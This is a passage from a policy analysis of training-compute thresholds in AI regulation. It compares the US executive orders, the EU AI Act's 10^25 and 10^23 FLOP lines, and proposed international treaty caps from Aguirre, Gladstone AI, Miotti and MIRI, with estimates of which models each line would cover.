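If these reports are right, the 2026 framework still focuses on the most advanced models, as the 2023 threshold did. David Sacks, an investor who took part in the White House discussions, said officials meant the order to cover models that are a real step up in cyber ability, not every new version of an existing model. This is close to the 2023 official's idea of catching the next generation, but it uses test results instead of compute.

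A developer cannot escape a definition based on ability by building an equally capable model with less compute. But such a definition applies later in a model's development, because testers need a model to test, and the government reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. The 2023 order required a report at the planning stage. By the time of a pre-release test, a developer may already have used the model internally for months.

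Because the standard in the 2026 order is secret, a developer has to ask the government whether it has a duty. A public number would let developers work this out themselves and let outsiders check, at least roughly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* also objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money. Even Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street, who often opposes AI regulation, told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

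Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since developers could otherwise train their models on them, but the framework's scope can still be public.

### Political feasibility or risk?

Critics of the 10^26 line argue that it reflects what was politically possible and has little to do with risk. They are largely right about where the number came from. The official explained it in terms of which models existed, and did not mention any dangerous ability that might appear at 10^26. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then led the research division of the AI company Cohere, wrote in 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute thresholds as a proxy for risk.

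Some supporters defended the line on political grounds. In an online discussion of *On the Executive Order*, a commentary on the 2023 order, one participant called 10^26 "extremely high" for a reporting requirement, given that many developers admit their technology could cause human extinction. Another replied that the reaction would have been quite bad if the order had immediately affected companies other than the major labs. This person thought a much lower line would have been a strategic error and very hard to sell to the Biden administration.

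But a number chosen for political reasons can still work as a reporting line. The line only has to cover models whose abilities nobody knows yet, so that the government hears about them, and it need not mark the point where danger begins. Toner described the thinking behind the order in roughly these terms. A few companies were telling the government that they did not know what their systems could do and that the systems might be dangerous, so the government asked to know more. If people have already tested everything below the line, the government mainly lacks information about what lies above it. If a reported model turns out to be harmless, the only harm done is some unnecessary paperwork.

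This defence works only if the tests on existing models were good enough to rule out serious harm, including after users fine-tune the models or give them new tools. That was a matter of judgement in 2023, and Wiener himself claimed only that it was true on the evidence available at the time. The defence also requires new models below the line to resemble the older, tested ones, and this stopped being true fairly quickly.

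GPT-5 is the clearest example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained this model, its new flagship in August 2025, with about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate puts GPT-5 below the line, even though it was just the kind of untested model the line was meant to catch. A broader rule for counting compute might put it above the line, but the order did not set one.

Some people had predicted this. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, said in 2024 that the compute metric had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete, because developers were doing more with smaller models. Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, had warned when the order came out that companies might aim for the same performance with less compute to stay below the line. There is little sign that this happened. Companies had a much stronger reason to save compute, because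 it is very expensive.

So the defence was sound in October 2023 and had become weak by August 2025. A line just above current models can be justified for a reporting duty, but only while compute remains a fair guide to which models are new and untested. The justification also weakens once regulators have examined many models above 10^26 and found them harmless, because reporting another one like them then brings little benefit.

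LawAI, a legal research institute, raised both problems in its comments on the draft of California's expert report. LawAI called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy and warned that, by default, a law would soon stop covering the systems it was written for. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who supported SB 1047 as head of the Future of Life Institute, agreed that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but called this a poor argument for having no rule.

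The 2023 order gave the Commerce Department the power to change the threshold without going back to the president or Congress, but Commerce left it alone for the fifteen months the order lasted. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend a new threshold, and the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt it.

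## Why did the European Union draw its line close to GPT-4?

European Union negotiators agreed on their line less than six weeks after Biden signed his order, but they put it below GPT-4's estimated training compute rather than above it, as his order had. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That is a little under half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so the line covered the best models of the day as well as the next generation.

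Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, gives as examples easier access to chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

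Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text of the rule, the test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above the line only creates a presumption that a model has them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the part of the preamble that explains the rule, calls compute one of several relevant approximations of capability and describes the line as an "initial threshold".

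The European Commission's 2025 guidelines explain how a provider can contest the presumption. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the line, which may be before training starts. It can include evidence that the model is not among the most advanced, such as test results or forecasts based on smaller models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to lift the classification, because the underlying risk remains and somebody has to keep managing it.

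The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and considers how far its compute exceeds 10^25. A provider whose model is only slightly over the line should therefore find it easier each year to win an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy or the tools it can use. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with a third of the compute at the line, could come under the stricter duties only through such a designation.

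### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

The European Parliament originally wanted rules for all foundation models, as general-purpose models were often called at the time. Tech Policy Press reported that after a round of talks on October 24, 2023, negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered system instead. It would place stricter duties on the most powerful models, and so mainly on leading providers, most of them outside Europe. Spain, which was chairing the talks for the member states, presented a draft on November 5.

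Germany, France and Italy then objected. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), they were under pressure from their own AI companies and wanted the industry to regulate itself through a code of conduct. The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. Whether to regulate the developers of these models at all was one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the talks, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*.

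To have tiers, negotiators needed a way to separate them. On December 1, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, proposed that the stricter duties begin once a model had a significant impact on society. This would have tied the rules to real effects, but a regulator can observe those only after release. RCG, an organisation that studies global catastrophic risks, suggested a first threshold at 10^24 FLOP. It counted seven models above that level and thought they might be risky enough to deserve special attention.

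The final round of negotiations ended on December 8 after 37 hours, according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023). The negotiators do not seem to have published their reasons for choosing 10^25. The Commission later said the line is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, give the same explanation but call it only "likely". They wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and Heim was a co-author, so they would have been well placed to find a fuller account if one existed.

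It is clearer which models people had in mind. Deutsch (2023) reported in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* that the deal would limit how the advanced ChatGPT model could operate. Verdict cited experts who said that only GPT-4 met the threshold. The legal scholar Hacker (2023) wrote on December 9 that GPT-4 was over it, and that Gemini and one or two other models might be too. This was a good guess. On current figures, Gemini 1.0 Ultra used about five times the threshold and Inflection-2 was almost exactly on it.

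After the Commission's press conference, Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply* called it completely unclear whom the strictest rules were for. Even for GPT-4, only outside estimates put the training compute above the threshold.

It is unclear from public accounts of the talks whether anyone seriously considered 10^26. Negotiators must have known the number from Biden's order, but it would have been a poor fit for the European law. That order was aimed at untested models, so it could leave GPT-4 out, whereas the AI Act defines its upper tier by comparison with the most advanced existing models. With a line at 10^26, no known model would have been presumed to belong to that tier, including those that set its standard.

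Setting the line at 10^25 may also have made the deal easier for France and Germany to accept, since few if any European models seemed to be above it in December 2023. This is a guess based on the timing and who had objected, and there is no direct evidence for it.

Hacker approved of the duties above the line but thought the line was too high. RCG's count suggests that a line at 10^24 would have started the stricter tier with about seven models, while Hacker could name at most four above 10^25.

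### The lower line at 10^23

The AI Act also sets lighter duties for all general-purpose models. Providers must document how they built the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act sets no compute threshold for this tier. Its preamble says only that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general.

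In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that added a compute threshold to this description. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from text. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick, shows that the working paper for the public consultation had proposed 10^22 FLOP.

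Unlike the negotiators in 2023, the Commission published the calculation behind its figure. It estimated the compute of eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters, without naming them:

| Model | Parameters | Data or chip time | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (language) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B (images) | 1 billion | 200,000 A100-hours | 10^23 |
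| C (language) | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| G (language) | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| D (language) | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| F (language) | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| E (language) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| H (language) | 1 billion | 370,000 H100-hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |

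The line is a little below this group's median of about 1.6 × 10^23. Only Model A is clearly below the line. It has the most parameters, but its developer trained it on much less data than most of the others.

The two figures based on chip time are less certain than the rest, because the Commission assumed 50% utilisation for both. At 40%, Model B's figure would fall to about 8.6 × 10^22, below the line. Model H's figure looks too high. A model with a billion parameters would have to train on about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model in the table. Either the chips ran at much less than 50% utilisation or they spent part of the time on other work. Correcting Model H's figure would not move the line, though, because the other seven are still spread around 10^23.

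The choice of reference models mattered far more than errors of this kind. The Commission's earlier list included several models below 10^23, which universities and non-profit groups had trained only for research. The Commission dropped them as unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover, and the line rose tenfold. This was reasonable for a law about commercial products, but it means the line depends heavily on who picks the models.

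Even "a billion parameters" does not determine a model's training compute. A model of that size reaches 10^22 FLOP after 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion, which is more text than DeepSeek used for V3. The Commission described 10^23 as typical for models of that size at the time of writing. The 10^23 line already covers Model C, which has only 600 million parameters. If developers keep training small models on more data, the typical figure will rise and the line will cover more models with about a billion parameters.

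The guidelines are not binding and allow exceptions on both sides. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually capable model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP may count. GPT-3, from 2020, would be over the line. A mistake about this line does little harm, since the duties are mostly paperwork.

### Clark's prediction

In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when it drafted the law. He based this on the cost of training. He assumed H100 chips at $2 an hour, working in 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, and added 50% for bugs and failed attempts. On these assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $10 million and one of 10^26 about $104 million. He argued that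 very few companies had probably spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that the French company Mistral had done so with its Mistral Large model.

A year later, the Commission was still using a higher cost estimate. In its questions and answers, it cited Epoch AI for a cost of tens of millions of euros to reach the line, and said that a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. Epoch AI's figure may include more than the rent for the chips. But anyone who overestimates the cost of a run severalfold will expect fewer companies to attempt one.

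Clark was right about the number of models. Hacker had counted between one and four in December 2023, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33. Erben, Negele and colleagues forecast the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their ranges together ran from 25 to 2,007 models. The top figure is hard to take seriously for planning, but even the bottom one is several times what people had in mind when negotiations ended.

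His prediction about companies is harder to judge, because EU lawmakers do not seem to have published a forecast. By mid-2025, at least seven developers had a model estimated to be at or above the line: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Inflection AI. At least three (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Inflection AI) already had one by the end of 2023, so the number of companies seems to have grown much less than the number of models. Epoch AI also counts models worldwide, while the Act covers only those on the European market.

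### The request to raise the line to 10^26

In 2025 companies asked the Commission to raise the line before the duties took effect that August. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that 10^25 was too blunt and caught models less capable than those the law was meant to cover. It asked for 10^26 in the near term, but preferred capability tests to a compute threshold in the long run.

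The submission also acknowledged that a compute line can miss large performance gains that developers achieve with relatively little compute. Raising the line would make that problem worse.

Companies have an interest in fewer duties, but Erben, Negele and colleagues also recommended 10^26. They wanted the line to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that the regulator could examine each one properly. At 10^25, they argued, it would also cover older models that probably posed no systemic risk. The regulator's staffing lends this argument some support. When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each model on Epoch AI's list a year earlier. However, providers do most of the testing themselves, so the unit does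 not have to evaluate every model from scratch.

The main argument for leaving the line unchanged is that the same compute produces a better model every year. Erben, Negele and colleagues acknowledge that this points towards lowering the line if the aim is to keep covering models of a given ability, but they leave policymakers to decide whether it is. The Act's wording suggests it isn't, because it ties the upper tier to the state of the art. On that reading, a model that was among the best in 2023 can leave the tier once others have overtaken it, which gives the companies' position some support.

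But a line at 10^26 would not identify the state of the art either, because Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was below it. If the Commission had raised the line in time for August 2025, as the companies asked, OpenAI could have released GPT-5 that month without any presumption of systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B, which is a year older, would also have escaped the presumption. The companies wanted to exempt the older model, but a line based on compute alone cannot do that without also exempting GPT-5.

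Raising the line would also shift work from providers to the Commission. At present, the provider of an outdated model above 10^25 has to show that the model is no longer among the most advanced. With a line at 10^26, the Commission would have to find models like GPT-5 and designate them one at a time. A small regulator is probably better off receiving a few unnecessary notifications than building those cases itself, as long as it can quickly handle requests from providers of older models.

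The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Commission has a legal duty to update the line when necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to do so, but it had made no commitment. The line in the official text was still 10^25 in late July, after lawmakers had amended other parts of the Act. If Epoch AI is right that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, even a line there would soon cover more than the 10 to 20 models that Erben, Negele and colleagues had in mind.

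## What would a treaty cap near today's largest models do?

A developer can exceed the American and European compute thresholds by accepting the duties that come with them. Several other proposals would ban training above roughly the same level, so nobody could train a model much larger than those that already exist.

The best-known early proposal for a cap near the largest existing models came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter gave no numerical threshold, so developers would have struggled to tell whether it covered a training run they had not yet started.

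Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute but was writing in a personal capacity, later turned the idea into a permanent limit. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) at first left the figure blank, though he thought GPT-4's level of roughly 10^25 FLOP might mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. A 2024 revision gave 10^26 as an example. In 2025 he raised the cap to 10^27 in the chapter "How to not build AGI" of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He noted in a footnote that this was more than anyone had yet used to train a model, and that a larger or smaller number might be justified.

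Both of Aguirre's figures were about twice the largest known training run at the time (Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2024 and Grok-3 in 2025). He raised the cap tenfold to keep it just above the frontier. Anyone who defines a freeze by current models will have to keep raising the cap for as long as negotiations last, so the freeze will begin at a higher level of ability.

Aguirre can accept a fairly high cap because he doesn't rely on it alone. He concedes in *Keep the Future Human* that a compute limit is unlikely to stop AI that could badly disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. His cap is a backstop against runaway superintelligence. He would regulate AI below the cap through licences and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless.

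His counting rule, in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*, is stricter than most. A model's total includes the compute of any larger model that helped generate its training data, but not that of discarded trial runs. For example, if xAI trained a new model on Grok 4's output, the new model would start with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP already counted and could add only about that much more before reaching the cap.

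The US government would first ask companies to comply with the cap, and could withdraw the request if other countries did not follow. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and create an agency to enforce it. The agency could lower the cap to compensate for better methods, or raise it if developers could give very strong guarantees of safety.

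### Bans, licences and conditional pauses

Tolga Bilge's draft treaty sets its ban even closer to GPT-4, at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about a fifth above Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The estimate is so uncertain that GPT-4 itself might be over the limit.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, which would stop training only when tests reveal a problem. They don't specify a compute threshold, leaving AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, to set and revise it. Developers could train above the threshold while the institutes audited the model at intervals, and governments would have to pause the work if an institute found an unacceptable risk. This avoids banning harmless models, but it depends heavily on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues note that the science of testing is immature and cite the British institute's statement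 that its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, partly through national licences. In a licensing brief for American policymakers, ControlAI puts the threshold for a training licence at 10^25 FLOP. A developer that met the safety requirements could exceed this threshold, so it isn't a cap either.

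### Working backwards from time

In 2022 the US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, to report on the technology's risks. The resulting action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), based its limits on how long it would take someone to train, from scratch, a model that equals the best existing one. It calls this the breakout timeline. Nuclear arms control has a similar measure, the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb.

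The example rules aim for a breakout timeline of 18 months for a GPT-4 equivalent, under worst-case assumptions. Contingency planners would work out how much warning the government needs, and regulators would set thresholds to provide it.

The warning time a government wants can be roughly converted into a limit on hardware. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and chips run at 40% utilisation, about 1,100 H100s would need 18 months to repeat the run. A government that wants 18 months' warning therefore has to know about every larger cluster. Harris and colleagues' worst-case assumptions would presumably give a lower limit. If better methods cut the compute needed by two thirds, the same chips would finish in six months, and the limit would have to fall to about 370 chips to restore the 18 months.

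This approach is attractive because governments can plan around a period of warning, whereas a FLOP count means little to most officials. They don't need to know the exact compute at which AI becomes dangerous, although someone still has to decide which model is worth guarding.

Publishing a model's parameters defeats the approach completely, because other people can then download the model instead of rebuilding it. Gladstone's report therefore urged the authorities to consider outlawing publishing powerful models' parameters, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Five months after Gladstone delivered the report, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B as an open-weight model. It was at least as capable as the original GPT-4 on most tests, so after its release no limit on chips could have restored the 18 months.

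### Where did Gladstone put its ban?

Published accounts differ on the level of compute above which the plan would ban training. TIME reported that the plan calls for Congress to outlaw training above a certain level, which a new agency could set, for example, just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and reviewed the plan in detail, described thresholds at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, with a ban above the last. That is the same as the European threshold and below the estimates for both GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

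The executive summary gives no FLOP figures that would settle which account is right. Mowshowitz is probably right about the number, because he reproduced a chart from the section on tiers, while TIME described the level in words. Both accounts could be accurate if Gladstone believed that GPT-4 and Gemini had used less than 10^25 FLOP. That is just within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 but unlikely for Gemini.

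One of the plan's authors replied to Mowshowitz that all the numbers were examples meant to show how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, not recommendations, and that any specific figure might be out of date within months. Mowshowitz answered that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway.

He thought it unreasonable to ask for a ban at 10^25 without much stronger evidence of danger, since models above that level were already in wide use. The lowest ban he considered sane and realistic was 10^27, nearly fifty times the estimate for GPT-4, and he expected a real one would more likely be set at 10^28. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the US government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt any such ban without an outside shock.

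### The case for stopping at the frontier

Like the American reporting threshold, a cap just above existing models would leave current products alone and affect few developers. Inspectors would not have to search for copies of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Lower caps would be harder to enforce. Epoch AI warns that the number of published models well below the frontier could easily be four times its projections.

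People also have experience with the models a cap would allow. OpenAI alone serves about a billion users, according to Epoch AI. Aguirre concludes that the risks of existing systems are probably manageable if governments make the effort. Widespread use is good evidence about common failures, because somebody would have noticed them, but weaker evidence about rare and deliberate misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, where a single case could be catastrophic.

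Aguirre thinks the world would give up surprisingly little under such a cap. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who said that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained a larger one. Some of the most useful scientific systems are small. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A developer under a cap could use half its allowance for general training and the other half to make the model excellent at one job.

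Aguirre accepts that some benefits, such as cures for diseases, would probably arrive later. He argues that a delay can be ended at any time, while the release of an uncontrollable AI may be impossible to undo. This is persuasive if the risk is substantial. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny would see the deaths of people waiting for a cure as the larger loss, and would consider the delay reckless.

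### No margin for better methods

Aguirre argues that better algorithms, data and prompts could make models considerably more capable without more compute, and lists this as an advantage of the cap. It is also the main objection to the cap, because next year's methods will produce different models from the ones people have tested at the same level of compute. A cap that starts at the frontier leaves no safety margin for those changes.

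AI would still have advanced beyond its 2024 level under a cap of 10^26 FLOP set that year. The cap would have stopped Grok-3 and Grok 4, and probably GPT-4.5, but OpenAI could still have trained GPT-5, the more capable successor to GPT-4.5. The cap might have slowed OpenAI somewhat, since what it learned from GPT-4.5 may have helped it build GPT-5.

A legal limit could also speed up the search for more efficient training methods. One online commenter on Mowshowitz's review pointed out that researchers who cannot use more FLOP will prioritize saving it, which weakens the link between compute and danger that the limit relies on. The added incentive may be modest, since compute is already expensive. It would be largest for the leading developers, which can now buy more compute when they lack better methods.

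Aguirre would allow the cap to be lowered as methods improve. If the agency keeps doing this, a cap that starts just above existing models will soon fall below them and lose the political advantage of leaving them alone. Another reader doubted that regulators would ever tighten a threshold and thought the first one should therefore be low enough to account for future progress, even if that meant excluding GPT-4. Gladstone suggested exploring a block on publishing research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this might harm American industry and prove unworkable.

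A frontier cap would also leave the largest data centres in operation. A fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could reach a cap of 10^26 in about nine days, so a government that relied on occasional inspections might discover a violation too late. Aguirre proposes building the limit into the hardware, so that chips in large clusters stop working unless an outside body keeps renewing their permission. The treaty would then depend at least as much on the security of those chips as on the level of the cap.

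### Whom would each cap bind?

The largest known American training run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Evidence on Chinese models is thinner. To find large ones, Epoch AI checked two Chinese leaderboards for models that outscored those known to be just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Yi Lightning. Its list of models above 10^25 includes ByteDance's Doubao-pro, though the estimate is doubtful. The best-documented large Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, used about 1/150 as much compute as Grok 4.

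These figures do not include the largest models of 2026. The table shows which of the models discussed so far would have been illegal to train under each cap, and how much DeepSeek could have increased its training compute from V3 before reaching that cap.

| Cap (FLOP) | American models over the cap | Chinese models over the cap | Growth left after DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | All those below, plus smaller ones such as gpt-oss-120B and Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 72B, Doubao-pro | None |
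| 10^25 | GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 and those below | Doubao-pro | 3 times |
| 10^26 | Grok-3, Grok 4, probably GPT-4.5, possibly Claude Opus 4 | None known | 30 times |
| 10^27 | None known | None known | 300 times |

Only the lowest cap would have stopped both the best-known American models and the best-known Chinese ones. A cap of 10^25 would have banned nearly every American flagship model since GPT-4 while allowing DeepSeek to train V3 and R1. A cap of 10^26 would have constrained a few American developers and, as far as anyone knows, no Chinese ones.

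A cap of 10^27 would bind American developers first as well. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, xAI would have reached 10^27 about five months after the release of Grok 4, and DeepSeek would reach it about three and a half years after the release of V3, in mid-2028.

Chinese developers may find it hard to keep up that pace, because they have far fewer chips. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. But the sevenfold gap in total capacity is much smaller than the gap between the two countries' largest known training runs, so Chinese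 companies could get closer to the American frontier by putting more of their chips into a single run.

Critics object both that a cap would lock in the leaders' advantage and that it would let everyone else catch up. The result depends on where the cap is set. If it is below some existing models and their owners may keep using them, nobody else can ever legally match those models. Mowshowitz raised this objection to the 10^25 tier, which he thought would either give existing models a permanent monopoly or force companies to withdraw them. If the cap is above every existing model, other developers can train larger models until they reach it, and the leaders lose their advantage in training compute.

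Even then, the leaders would have more chips for experiments and for serving users, as well as any better methods they kept secret. Aguirre still expects the largest companies to lose some of their market advantage, because only they can now afford the largest runs. He welcomes this as a check on the concentration of power. But it also makes safety harder to maintain, because as more companies and countries reach the cap, more of them are close to crossing it and inspectors have more places to watch.

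This makes a frontier cap hard for the United States to accept, because its training compute would stop growing at once while China's could keep growing for years. An American government would agree only if it feared the next generation of models more than Chinese models as good as its own. At first, China would have to accept inspections and give up the chance to overtake the United States in training compute, but little else. Its commitment would not really be tested until its own developers reached the cap, when it might depend less on American chips.

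The parties would also have to agree on how much compute the largest existing models used. In 2024 Mowshowitz's 10^27 was far above any known model, but by the end of 2025 OpenAI had enough chips for a run of that size. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, forecasters judge whether anyone will reach 10^27 before June 2027. The answer will depend on developers' statements where they exist and on outside estimates otherwise. A cap of 10^27 in a treaty signed now might be above every existing model or already below several of them, and only the developers could tell the negotiators which.

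## Why do some treaty drafts put the ban below existing models?

A cap just above today's largest models leaves no margin for better methods, and only the developers know exactly how much compute those models took. A much lower cap avoids both problems, but it also bans training new models as large as those already in use. Andrea Miotti's 2023 treaty and the 2025 MIRI draft both set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4.

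### The 2023 treaty

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed two compute thresholds. Above 10^24 FLOP, states would ban the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems for both civilian and military purposes. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers and users would have to follow safeguards such as outside audits, security measures and predictions of dangerous abilities. Another clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute, so a developer who built either with little compute would still break the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues credit the treaty to Miotti and Akash Wasil, although the current text names only Miotti.

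The ban on possession and use makes this treaty unusually strict. The ban has no exception for existing models, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4 and destroy its copies. Miotti may not have meant to go that far, since the treaty's summary mentions only a duty not to develop systems above the threshold. By mid-2025 the ban would also have covered dozens of other models, many of them open-weight, and no government could find every copy of an open-weight model.

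*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a policy paper from the same autumn, described 10^24 FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT". That is a loose anchor, because ChatGPT is a product that has run on several models. OpenAI launched it on a successor to GPT-3 and later added GPT-4. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, almost 70 times as much.

The paper also supports a low cap with general reasons to expect powerful AI soon. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected machines to match the human brain in the 2020s. GPT-4 did better than most people on a bar exam. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. These reasons would support a cap at 10^23 or 10^25 just as well. Moravec's forecast is especially hard to use for setting a cap, because it compared how fast computers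 and brains compute, while the cap limits the total computation used in training.

A more practical reason is that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would not affect most of it. Miotti also considers the risks of setting the threshold too low or too high, but seems to swap the two. He warns that human-level AI could emerge if the threshold is too low, even though a lower threshold is stricter.

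The treaty's lower threshold, 10^21 FLOP, would cover even small training runs. A single H100 chip, working in 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed, would reach it in about 12 days, at a cost of roughly $700 at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used. *Taking control* would allow training in the middle tier only if the developer gave positive evidence of safety, and it concedes that AI experts do not know how to provide this. If regulators held the treaty's middle tier to that standard, the ban would in practice begin at 10^21 FLOP, about a three-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. The treaty calls only for "appropriate regulations and safeguards", which a regulator could interpret much more leniently.

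### MIRI's reasons for the same number

The MIRI draft of November 2025 has the same cap as Miotti's treaty but treats existing models very differently. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* kept all the draft's thresholds, and Scher and colleagues published the draft in conference proceedings that July.

| | 2023 treaty | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Ban above 10^24 FLOP |
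| Regulated or supervised tier | From 10^21 | From 10^22 |
| Further training of existing models | No separate limit | Ban above 10^23 |
| Use of existing models above 10^24 | Illegal | Legal |
| Training methods | No restriction | Approved methods only, in runs above 10^22 |
| Exemptions from the ban | None | Possible for medicine, self-driving cars, safety tests and other uses the technical body considers safe |

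MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for a conservative cap because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous AI. MIRI calls its cap a gamble that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement takes effect. The lower threshold relies on a second bet, that illegal research after that date would not reduce the compute needed to 10^22 FLOP.

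The 10^24 FLOP cap comes from the reference models, since ignorance alone would support 10^23 or 10^25 equally well. Scher and colleagues put the cap slightly below DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 because they do not expect models of that size to be dangerous with current methods. MIRI describes the cap both as a little below near-frontier models and as far below the frontier. Both are fair, because the cap is about a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute and a five-hundredth of Grok 4's.

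MIRI then argues that current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. There were also anecdotes of AI speeding up AI development inside the companies, and OpenAI planned to have a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Models have become much more capable since MIRI wrote this, which strengthens the argument. But most of the most worrying models were trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, so the evidence supports a cap below the frontier but doesn't show that it has to be that low.

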